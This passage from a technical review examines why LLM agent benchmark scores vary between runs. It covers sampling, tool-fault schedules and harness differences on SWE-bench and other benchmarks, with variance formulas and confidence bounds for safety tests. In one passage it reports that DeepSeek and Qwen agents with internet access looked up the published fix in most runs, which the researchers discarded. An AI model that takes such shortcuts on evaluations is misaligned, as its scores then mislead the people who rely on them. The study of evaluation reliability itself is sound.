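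Bjarnason and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B and DeepSWE-preview on their own GPUs with vLLM, which now has a batch-invariant mode. If they repeated the temperature-0 runs of these two models in that mode, any remaining spread in scores would have to come from the software around the model.

The same test wouldn't work for Devstral-2, which was accessed through a hosted service, and fixing the seed is no substitute. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), a hosted model received the same request 50 times with the same seed. The first three replies each contained a different program, and only 18 of the 50 programs were fully correct.

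### Solving a task once and solving it every time

Two other scores describe repeated attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent solved a task in c of m runs, we can estimate both by choosing k of those runs at random:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If an agent succeeded in eight of ten runs, there are 45 possible pairs of runs. One pair contains two failures and 28 contain two successes, so pass@2 is 44/45, or 98%, and pass^2 is 28/45, or 62%. A benchmark averages these values over its tasks.

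DeepSWE-preview, run with R2E-Gym at its suggested temperature, had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, pass@5 would be 88% and pass^5 only 0.5%. The agent must therefore solve some tasks nearly every time and many almost never.

Pass@k suits a user who can check the results and keep a good one, while pass^k suits a service that has to work every time. Neither metric shows why attempts differ. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives each task a single success probability that covers the model, harness and environment. That is enough to predict how often a system will succeed if conditions stay the same, but a developer who wants to make the system more reliable has to break the probability down.

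### The same documentation question, ten times

In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) looked for where repeated runs diverge in a deployed system that answers questions about product documentation. They asked 739 questions ten times each and checked whether the system retrieved the page known to contain the answer. It retrieved that page in 61.5% of all runs. It did so at least once for 69.4% of the questions and all ten times for 50.9%.

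The system therefore always found the page for about half of the questions, never found it for 30.6%, and sometimes found it for the remaining 18.5%. It succeeded on that last group in about 57% of runs on average, but a single run would make each of those questions look either solved or unsolved.

For each question, Gupta and colleagues compared every pair of runs, 33,255 pairs in all. A judge model decided that the two answers differed in meaning in 8,092 pairs. The researchers then looked for the earliest step at which the runs in those pairs had acted differently:

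| Where the two runs first differ | Share of the 8,092 pairs |
|---|---|
| Choice of tools or document collections | 5.9% |
| Reasoning before the first search | 10.9% |
| Number of searches in the first round | 20.1% |
| Content of the first searches | 5.4% |
| Second-round searches, or reasoning after a search | 14.3% |
| One run takes more steps | 12.2% |
| Slightly different search wording, with no clear first step | 10.2% |
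| Only the final answer | 18.0% |
| Other | 3.0% |

For example, to answer a question about administration and usage reports, one run made four parallel searches, including one on audit logs, while another made three narrower searches.

In the top four rows, which make up 42% of the pairs, the runs separated before any search results came back, so a slow search or reordered results can't have caused the split. If the system gave the model the same text in both runs, and a model also chose the tools, the splits began in the model. Gupta and colleagues attribute the variation mainly to sampling but note that the inference server may also contribute.

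The origin of the other splits is less clear. By the time those runs diverged, the model had usually received search results. The classification compares search queries and reasoning but not the returned documents, and it treats searches as matching if their wording is similar enough. When only the final answer differed, slightly different searches may therefore have returned different documents. In 185 of those pairs, the two answers contradicted each other. In one run, for instance, the model told the user that production sandboxes can't be reset, and in another that they can. Without the exact text that each model call received, we can't know whether the model or the retrieved documents caused the contradiction. The shares also depend on the similarity thresholds, and Gupta and colleagues did not test others.

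Changing the software may remedy even a split that begins in the model. Gupta and colleagues suggest making some planning decisions fixed functions of the question. For example, the harness could always run three searches in the first round. They have not tested whether this would make the answers more consistent or hurt their quality.

### Variance within and between schedules

The law of total variance makes it possible to measure how much of a system's variation comes from its schedule. Let Y be 1 if a run succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let W be the schedule. Then

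Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | W)] + Var(E[Y | W]).

The first part is the average variance among runs with the same schedule. The second is the variance of the success rates across schedules.

Suppose two schedules are equally likely, and a system succeeds 80% of the time under one and 40% under the other. A pass/fail result with success rate p has variance p(1 − p), so the variance is 0.16 under the first schedule and 0.24 under the second, or 0.20 on average. The two success rates each lie 0.2 from their mean of 0.6, which adds a variance of 0.04 between schedules and brings the total to 0.24.

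| System | Success rates under the two schedules | Variance within schedules | Variance between schedules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling model, affected by the schedule | 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Sampling model, unaffected by the schedule | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Deterministic model that succeeds under only one schedule | 1 and 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The two sampling systems have the same total variance because the variance of a pass/fail result depends only on the overall success rate. Someone who reruns a task without recording the schedule can't tell them apart, however many runs they do. The schedule can also have a large effect on reliability even if it accounts for little of the variance. In the top row, it halves the system's success rate but accounts for only a sixth of the variance.

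Benchmark researchers more often apply this law to tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from variation in a model's answers to the same question. For an agent, prediction noise would include variation from the model and the software around it.

Milletarì and Kundu show that the average score over M tasks has variance

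(τ² + E[σ²]) / M,

where τ² is the variance of the success probability across tasks and σ² is the variance of one task's measured pass rate. Repeating each task reduces only σ², while adding more tasks of the same kind reduces the effect of both.

### Running every seed under every schedule

A crossed experiment would run a task with every combination of several schedules and several model seeds. Each schedule would specify which tools fail, how long they take and in what order their results arrive. The models would run on a batch-invariant server, with a separate seed for each agent, so that the same text and seed always gave the same output. With two schedules and two seeds, the results might follow any of these patterns:

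| Schedule 1, seed 1 | Schedule 1, seed 2 | Schedule 2, seed 1 | Schedule 2, seed 2 | What decides the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | The schedule |
| Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | The seed |
| Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | The combination |

All three patterns have a success rate of 50%. In the bottom row, neither the schedule nor the seed predicts the result by itself. This interaction could occur if a short time limit hurts only runs where the model chooses a slow command. Applying the law of total variance to schedules alone would put all the variance within schedules for both the middle and bottom rows, and only the crossed experiment can distinguish them.

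The experimenter should also run each combination at least twice. If the repeats disagree, something that affects the result is still uncontrolled. In the AppWorld replays, it was the random-number generator's position. Existing leaderboards rarely allow this check. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly 30,000 agent runs from one leaderboard, but few combinations of model, harness and task appeared more than once, so the study couldn't separate effects specific to one combination from variation between runs.

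The experiment would need 128 runs per task to cover eight schedules and eight seeds with two repeats. Testing a single agent on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks would take 64,000 runs, more than Bjarnason and colleagues used for their whole study, so a small sample of tasks is more realistic.

Reusing a seed also doesn't reproduce the same sampling luck under every schedule. Once a timeout changes a prompt, the same random numbers are applied to different probabilities. Some of the model's contribution to the variation in scores will therefore appear as an interaction between seed and schedule, and the experiment can't attribute every percentage point to either the model or the software.

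### Repeating one stage at a time

Some studies have carried out simpler versions of this experiment. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores agents on how much they speed up scientific programs. Rescoring the same finished programs, without calling a model, moved a run's score by about 1.5 points. Across complete runs, the standard deviation was 2.5 points for GPT-6 Astra and 4.4 for Hy4-Preview. Variances add, so we compare the squares of these figures. The scoring stage accounts for (1.5/2.5)², or about 36%, of the variance for GPT-6 Astra and about 12% for Hy4-Preview. These shares are rough because each agent ran only three times.

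Scoring adds almost nothing to the variation between runs when the score doesn't depend on speed. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each, and the typical standard deviation of the program's accuracy score was 0.0107. Running a finished program again changed its score by about 0.0002. The rest of the variation came from the agent, the model and the hosted service, whose effects can't be separated because the researchers did not control what the service did from run to run.

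*Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) tested a robot-control model in a deterministic simulator. Three runs from the same starting seed gave conflicting outcomes on 39% to 60% of seeds. When the researchers also fixed the model's sampling, three repeats agreed on all 100 seeds tested.

*Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents* (2026) did the reverse, giving simulated continuations of a game the same random events while the agent still sampled its actions independently. This removed about 69% of the variation between continuations. The results differ because the game has random events and the robot simulator doesn't, so neither result gives a general figure for how much variation comes from an agent's environment.

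### Giving different runs the same tool faults

In *Luck Is Not Skill*, Sakib (2026) added random faults to the simulated office tools that a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, used to handle customer requests. Each tool call had a 25% chance of a fault, such as a temporary error, a rate limit or outdated data. For each of 16 tasks, Sakib drew eight fault schedules and ran the model eight times under each.

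Differences between schedules accounted for 33% to 38% of the variance in success at the start of training and 44% to 53% after 100 training steps. Sakib chose the faults to have a noticeable effect, so these shares may not apply to real tools. The remaining variance includes interactions in which a fault matters only if the model responds badly, so it can't be attributed to the model alone.

To give two runs the same faults, Sakib ties each random draw to an event, identified by the tool, the record it uses and how many times the run has tried that call. The second attempt to look up a certain order then gets the same draw in every run that shares the schedule. If the faults were listed in order, with the third tool call set to fail, that fault would occur at a different point in the work of a run that made one extra call at the beginning. Even with draws tied to events, the results of the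 same attempt can differ between runs, because they also depend on what happened earlier in each run, such as a rate limit that is still active or a change the agent has already made.

Sharing a schedule makes it easier to compare two runs. If their results are Yᵢ and Yⱼ, then

Var(Yᵢ − Yⱼ) = 2(V_between + V_within) with separate schedules, and

Var(Yᵢ − Yⱼ) = 2V_within with a shared one.

In the example with success rates of 0.8 and 0.4, sharing the schedule reduces this variance from 0.48 to 0.40. Sharing schedules can also help a researcher compare two agents if both tend to do well or badly under the same schedules. If the schedules that hurt one agent help the other, sharing makes the comparison noisier.

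For estimating an overall success rate, sharing a schedule is a disadvantage. If a fraction λ of the variance lies between schedules, G runs under one schedule are worth only

G / (1 + (G − 1)λ)

independent runs. With eight runs and λ = 0.35, that is about 2.3. A researcher comparing two agents should therefore give both agents the same schedule within each repetition but draw a new schedule for the next.

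Sakib mainly wanted to improve training by comparing runs that had encountered the same faults. Models trained this way finished with a success rate of 66.8%, compared with 61.8% when the runs had separate faults, but the experiment did not meet the criterion for faster learning that Sakib had set in advance.

### No failures in a thousand safety tests

A safety test may aim to show that a system never does something harmful, such as deleting a customer's records. If each of n independent runs has probability p of failing, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

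p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 runs without a failure, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this kind of calculation to tests in which researchers try to make a model produce harmful output. Ruling out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence takes 299 tests without a failure.

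Kaur points out that a failure rate depends on the model and on how the testers try to provoke a failure, score the results and choose their samples. For a multi-agent system, the samples include schedules and operating conditions as well as prompts.

Suppose a system deletes records only when a backup tool times out, and the tool times out in 2% of real runs. If testers use a fast simulated tool that never times out, 1,000 tests without a failure put an upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate in runs without a timeout, but provide no information about runs with one. The overall failure rate could be as high as 0.98 × 0.3% + 2%, or about 2.3%. A test machine with unusually generous resource limits could hide failures in the same way.

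The runs must also be independent. Running a deterministic system 100 times under each of ten schedules gives 1,000 results but only ten separate observations. Even if the ten schedules are a random sample of those in real use and none causes a failure, the 95% upper bound on the share of schedules that cause one is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%.

Testers can get a much tighter bound if they know which conditions to produce. If they add 300 independent runs in which the backup tool times out, and again see no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate in that condition is below about 1%. Weighting each condition's bound by how often the condition occurs lowers the overall bound from 2.3% to about 0.31%. The guaranteed confidence falls from 95% to 90%, because both bounds have to hold. The calculation assumes that the testers know how often timeouts occur in real use and that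 no other untested condition matters.

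## Changing the harness compared with rerunning it

If a score rises by three points after a developer changes the harness, the developer can't attribute the gain to the new harness without knowing how much the score varies when the same harness is rerun. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) of Shandong University measured the effects of changing the harness and of rerunning it on the same SWE-bench Verified tasks, using three harnesses. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model a single command-line tool and never summarizes a long history. Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode add separate tools for reading and editing files, and both shorten the history when it gets too long.

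Seven models ran in all three harnesses on the 45 hardest tasks. Liu and Han then counted how often a task passed in one run and failed in another:

| What differed between the two runs | Pairs of runs | Median share of tasks with a different result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22 | 13% |
| The harness | 21 | 13% |
| The model | 70 | 26% |

The agents' behaviour followed the same pattern. Liu and Han compared the sets of source files that two runs edited, using a score that is 1 when the sets are identical. The score averaged 0.80 for reruns, 0.79 after a change of harness and 0.74 after a change of model.

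### What equal flip rates can hide

A harness can improve an agent without changing these rates much. When only two results are possible, as in the search experiment, the excess disagreement is the square of the change in probability. A harness that raised the chance of success by 10 points on every task would therefore add 10 points to the score but only one point to the flip rate, which is less than half a task out of 45.

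Liu and Han also checked whether each harness reliably won particular tasks. With the two Qwen models, they found 12 cases in which a pair of harnesses had different results on a task in both the first and the second run. The same harness won both times in five cases, and the winner changed in seven. When they compared the two models instead, the same model won both times in 10 of 15 cases, which looks more consistent but could also be chance (p = 0.30).

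The scores on the hardest tasks also can't show which harness is better for any one model. Two runs typically disagree on about six of the 45 tasks, and only those tasks help to distinguish the harnesses. If all six favour the same harness, the p-value is 2 × 0.5⁶, or about 0.03. If one favours the other harness, the p-value rises to 0.22. The test detects a true difference of 13 points only about half the time.

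### Equivalent within five points

Liu and Han used the other 447 tasks to test for equivalence, because failing to detect a difference doesn't show that there is none. They called two harnesses equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lay within 5 points of zero. They originally chose a margin of 10 points but tightened it after the runs to match what the larger set could detect.

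| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69.7% | 71.5%, 70.3% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 78.2% | 79.3% | 70.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.7%, 84.0% | 82.7%, 80.9% | 82.9%, 84.3% |

Where a cell has two values, the second is from a rerun. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent passed the equivalence test with both Qwen models. The interval for Qwen3.8-27B ran from 3.7 points in favour of mini-SWE-agent to 1.0 in favour of Claude Code, so a modest real difference is still possible.

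The DeepSeek row shows how a single run can mislead. Mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode were 0.2 points apart in the first run and 3.4 points apart in the second. The second gap was statistically significant on its own, but the gap over both runs was 1.8 points and not significant.

OpenCode's deficit of 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B is too large to dismiss in this way. OpenCode limited each model response to 32,000 tokens and did not ask the model to continue if it reached the limit. This ended 34 runs, of which 33 failed. Claude Code cut off responses in 52 runs, but it prompted the model to continue, and only one run ended at the limit. OpenCode's deficit falls by roughly half without the tasks where either harness's run ended at a limit or was lost to an infrastructure fault.

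Liu and Han then gave OpenCode the same prompt to continue and reran 41 tasks that it had failed after a cut-off response or without changing any files. It passed 63% of attempts with the prompt and 59% without it, so nearly all of the improvement came from running the tasks again. The same problem arose in Luan and colleagues' tests of repairs. The prompt was needed in only 15% of the repaired runs, because the model usually did not write such a long response the second time. Differences in response length had led to different results because of a fixed rule in the harness.

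With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode solved 27 of 45 in each of two runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. Averaged over all seven models, no harness had a detectable lead on those tasks, so OpenCode isn't generally worse.

### Costs that repeat

Differences in cost were much more consistent from run to run. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hardest tasks, Claude Code cost 3.2 times as much per task as OpenCode in the first run and 4.0 times as much in the second, but it did not solve detectably more tasks. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more than the cheapest.

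Part of the difference comes from the instructions and tool descriptions that a harness sends with every model call. These take about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. A harness that sends fewer of these tokens can still be expensive if the model takes more steps. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent cost slightly more than Claude Code, averaging 141 steps compared with 104.

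Dickson (2026), in *A coding agent’s harness can triple its cost*, describes a similar result from the University of California, Berkeley, where researchers ran seven models in Claude Code, Codex and a minimal harness called Pi, repeating each task three times. Changing the harness moved pass rates by only a few points but had a large effect on cost.

### A different harness is a different system

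Changing the harness isn't a random event, even though the flip rates are similar. A seed or a schedule can change each time someone runs the same system, but the harness stays the same until someone replaces it. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, points out that the harness determines what the model sees, which actions it can take and how its errors spread. In Edwards's terms, the harness is part of the specification, so changing it produces a different system even if the new one gets the same score.

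Someone who doesn't know about a change sees only that the old result no longer holds. During the Shandong study, DeepSeek retired DeepSeek-V4-Flash and began serving DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash under the same API name. With OpenCode, the old model had solved 19 of the 45 hardest tasks, and the new one solved 27 in each of two runs. A researcher who used the same model name before and after the switch might conclude that the agent was highly erratic, even though the new model's score did not vary between runs.

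A harness can also change without users noticing. Liu and Han cite a finding that popular harnesses have more than two releases a day, and their own Claude Code runs used versions from 2.1.259 to 2.1.280. They also tried a release from a year earlier with Claude Opus 5. The older release solved 34 of the hardest tasks, compared with 35 or 36 for the newer one, but cost less than half as much, mainly because it did not turn on the model's extended reasoning by default. Someone comparing only scores would probably miss the change. The trajectories would show large differences, but a reader might attribute them to the model.

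Repeated runs can help separate a constant shift from chance, as with the memory limits in Anthropic's tests. They can't identify what changed, so researchers also need to record their settings.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "harness card" for this purpose. The card lists time and step limits, tools, how the harness shortens the history, retry rules, logs, checks on output, and permissions. It describes only the harness, so researchers would also have to record the exact model release.

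Settings that seem minor belong on such a card. When Liu and Han first ran their tests with internet access, DeepSeek and Qwen agents looked up the published fix in 312 of 439 runs. Liu and Han discarded those results and blocked access. This broke OpenCode's search tools, because OpenCode downloads its search program on first use. Without that program, OpenCode scored 11 points lower on the hardest tasks with one Qwen model.

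### When the harness matters more than the model

Zhang and colleagues argue that, on long tasks with models of similar ability, the harness often affects the score more than the model does. They tested three models in three harnesses on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, running each combination twice. The minimal harness kept the full history and neither retried failed tools nor checked the model's work. The improved one shortened the history and retried failed tools. The full one also checked each step, validated the final output and could return to an earlier state.

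| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The variance between harnesses, averaged over the models, was 7.8 times the variance between models, averaged over the harnesses. Each model came first in one of the three harnesses, so the ranking from any one harness would be a poor guide to the rankings in the others.

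However, the repeated runs were surprisingly close, with the two scores differing by at most one point in all nine combinations. If two runs gave different results on 7 of the 100 tasks, which is about the rate for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on Liu and Han's larger set, nine pairs this close would occur less than once in 1,000 experiments. These repeats may understate the normal variation. The gains of 8.5 to 13 points from the minimal to the full harness are large enough that more variation would not erase them, but the changes in ranking depend on much smaller differences.

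Vats and Golev (2026) found smaller differences in success in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*. They ran two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a larger benchmark related to Terminal-Bench. With the same model, pass rates differed by at most 8 points, while OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as a harness called Goose. Each combination ran only once, so variation between runs might explain the gap in pass rates.

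The harnesses also failed in different ways. With both models, only OpenHands-SDK submitted work that appeared finished but failed the tests. Part of this pattern comes from the settings, since OpenCode had no turn limit and its long runs ended at the 15-minute time limit.

### Dividing the variation into four parts

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) provide the most complete division of score variation in *MedicalHarness*. They ran five models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each, for a total of 8,025 runs. The tasks involved clinical calculations, searching long patient histories, processing clinical data and using hospital websites. For each kind of task, they wrote the average score of model m in harness h on repetition σ as

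y = μ + αₘ + βₕ + γₘₕ + εₘₕσ.

Here μ is the overall average, α the effect of the model and β the effect of the harness. The interaction γ is positive when a model and harness do better together than their separate effects predict, and ε is the deviation of one repetition from that pair's average.

For example, the overall average in Zhang and colleagues' scores is 58.1%. GLM-5.1 averages 0.1 points above that and the full harness 5.1 points above it, so if the two effects simply added, GLM-5.1 with the full harness would score about 63.2%. It averaged 65.5% over two runs, so the interaction is about 2.3 points. The two runs scored 66% and 65%, each half a point from their average.

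Squaring each kind of effect and adding it up over all runs gives its share of the variation. The second row below applies the calculation to the scores from Zhang and colleagues:

| Study | Model | Harness | Interaction | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MedicalHarness*, average of four kinds of task | 58% | 12% | 12% | 18% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3% | 87% | 9% | 1% |

The choice of models and harnesses explains much of the contrast. Zhang and colleagues picked three models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard and compared a deliberately bare harness with an elaborate one. Wang and colleagues used models of more varied ability, and their harnesses were five finished products. Even within *MedicalHarness*, the result depended heavily on which models were included. On questions about long patient histories, the variance between harnesses was 0.64 times the variance between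 models with all five models, but 1.45 times with only three of them.

The 18% share for repeated runs also depends on the number of tasks, and each score averages only 23 to 32. With four times as many similar tasks, the share would fall to about 5% if tasks varied independently. It would be much higher for individual tasks, which Liu and Han's flip rates measure. The share includes all run-to-run variation, from both the models and the software around them. On the clinical data tasks, where agents rarely succeeded, repeated runs accounted for 40%, slightly more than the model did.

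Harnesses often differed more in whether the agent answered than in how good its answers were. The share of runs with an answer differed between harnesses by up to 54 points on the calculation and patient-history tasks. Scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points on questions that agents answered in every harness. A study that drops unanswered tasks could therefore miss most of the harness effect.

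### Conditions that bring out a difference

Many harness features matter only when a task needs them. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) compared two versions of one harness, using a model that could read only 20,480 tokens at a time. The version that shortened old tool results and responded to stalled work solved 72 of 169 tasks, while the version that sent the full history solved 43. Liu and Han gave their Qwen models a context about six times as long. Mini-SWE-agent still ran out of context on 11 of the hardest tasks with Qwen3.8-27B, but the other two harnesses solved only three of those, so better handling of the history would have changed few results.

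Wang and colleagues tested this more directly by switching features off one at a time in a harness they had built. With a limit of 65,536 tokens per request, turning off summaries of earlier history lowered Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's success on hospital websites from 44% to 5%, but made almost no difference on the calculation tasks. The finished products had higher limits and summarized in only 2% to 5% of runs, so summarization can't explain most of the differences between them.

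A small difference between harnesses can also grow over a long task. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, a November 2026 study, gives agents chains of coding requests, each starting from the code left by the previous one. The share of chains completed was 0 to 29 percentage points lower with other harnesses than with mini-SWE-agent. The largest drop was for GLM-5.3-Flash in Codex, and seven of the 12 comparisons were consistent with no difference. If one harness handled each request correctly 95% of the time and another 92%, they would complete about 60% and 43% of chains of ten independent requests, so the 3-point gap would grow to about 16 points.

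A poor connection to a benchmark can also make a harness look weak. Liu and Han cite a case in which the same harness and model scored 19.1% with a basic connection and 73.4% with a complete one. A reader given only one run and no description of the connection couldn't tell whether a low score came from the setup, the harness or chance.

### Harnesses designed to constrain variation

Some harnesses are designed to make results more predictable, even if that gives the model less freedom. Mandl and colleagues propose letting an agent work freely inside a controlled space and accepting its result only if it passes checks that the developers set in advance. In their example, an agent adds validation of bank account numbers to a payment system. One run passes every check. The harness rejects a second run because it uses an unapproved library. A third run passes with different code from the first.

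Such checks don't guarantee the same behaviour every time. If neither the requirements nor the tests cover account numbers with lowercase letters, one accepted version may allow them while another rejects them. Mandl and colleagues acknowledge this and have not yet tested their guidelines in practice. They also note that when a second model decides whether to approve a version, the result of the check can vary.

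Checking results can make them less repeatable. Suppose an agent produces the same faulty result 80% of the time and each of two acceptable results 10% of the time. Two runs disagree with probability 1 − (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²), or 34%. If the harness rejects the faulty result and retries until a result passes, each acceptable result appears half the time and two runs disagree 50% of the time. The system now returns an acceptable result every time instead of 20% of the time, but it is less consistent unless its users treat the two acceptable results as equivalent.

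*Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026) tested constraints on four combinations of model and task. The first harness moved through a fixed set of states, allowed one tool in each, validated the output and limited retries. It made runs significantly more reproducible in one combination and less reproducible in two, and had no detectable effect in the fourth. The tools, states and outputs were almost fully consistent, but the model still wrote a free-text plan before starting, and the strict comparison of trajectories counted every change in the plan's wording as a difference.

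The researchers then required each plan to follow a set format and made the model retry any that didn't. All four combinations became fully reproducible by the study's measure, and task success also rose. Mandl and colleagues describe the same work more cautiously, saying that it made most configurations fully reproducible. A harness can therefore remove measured variation without changing the model. But much of the variation removed here was in how the model worded its plans, so the consistency of the agents' actions probably improved less than the measure suggests.
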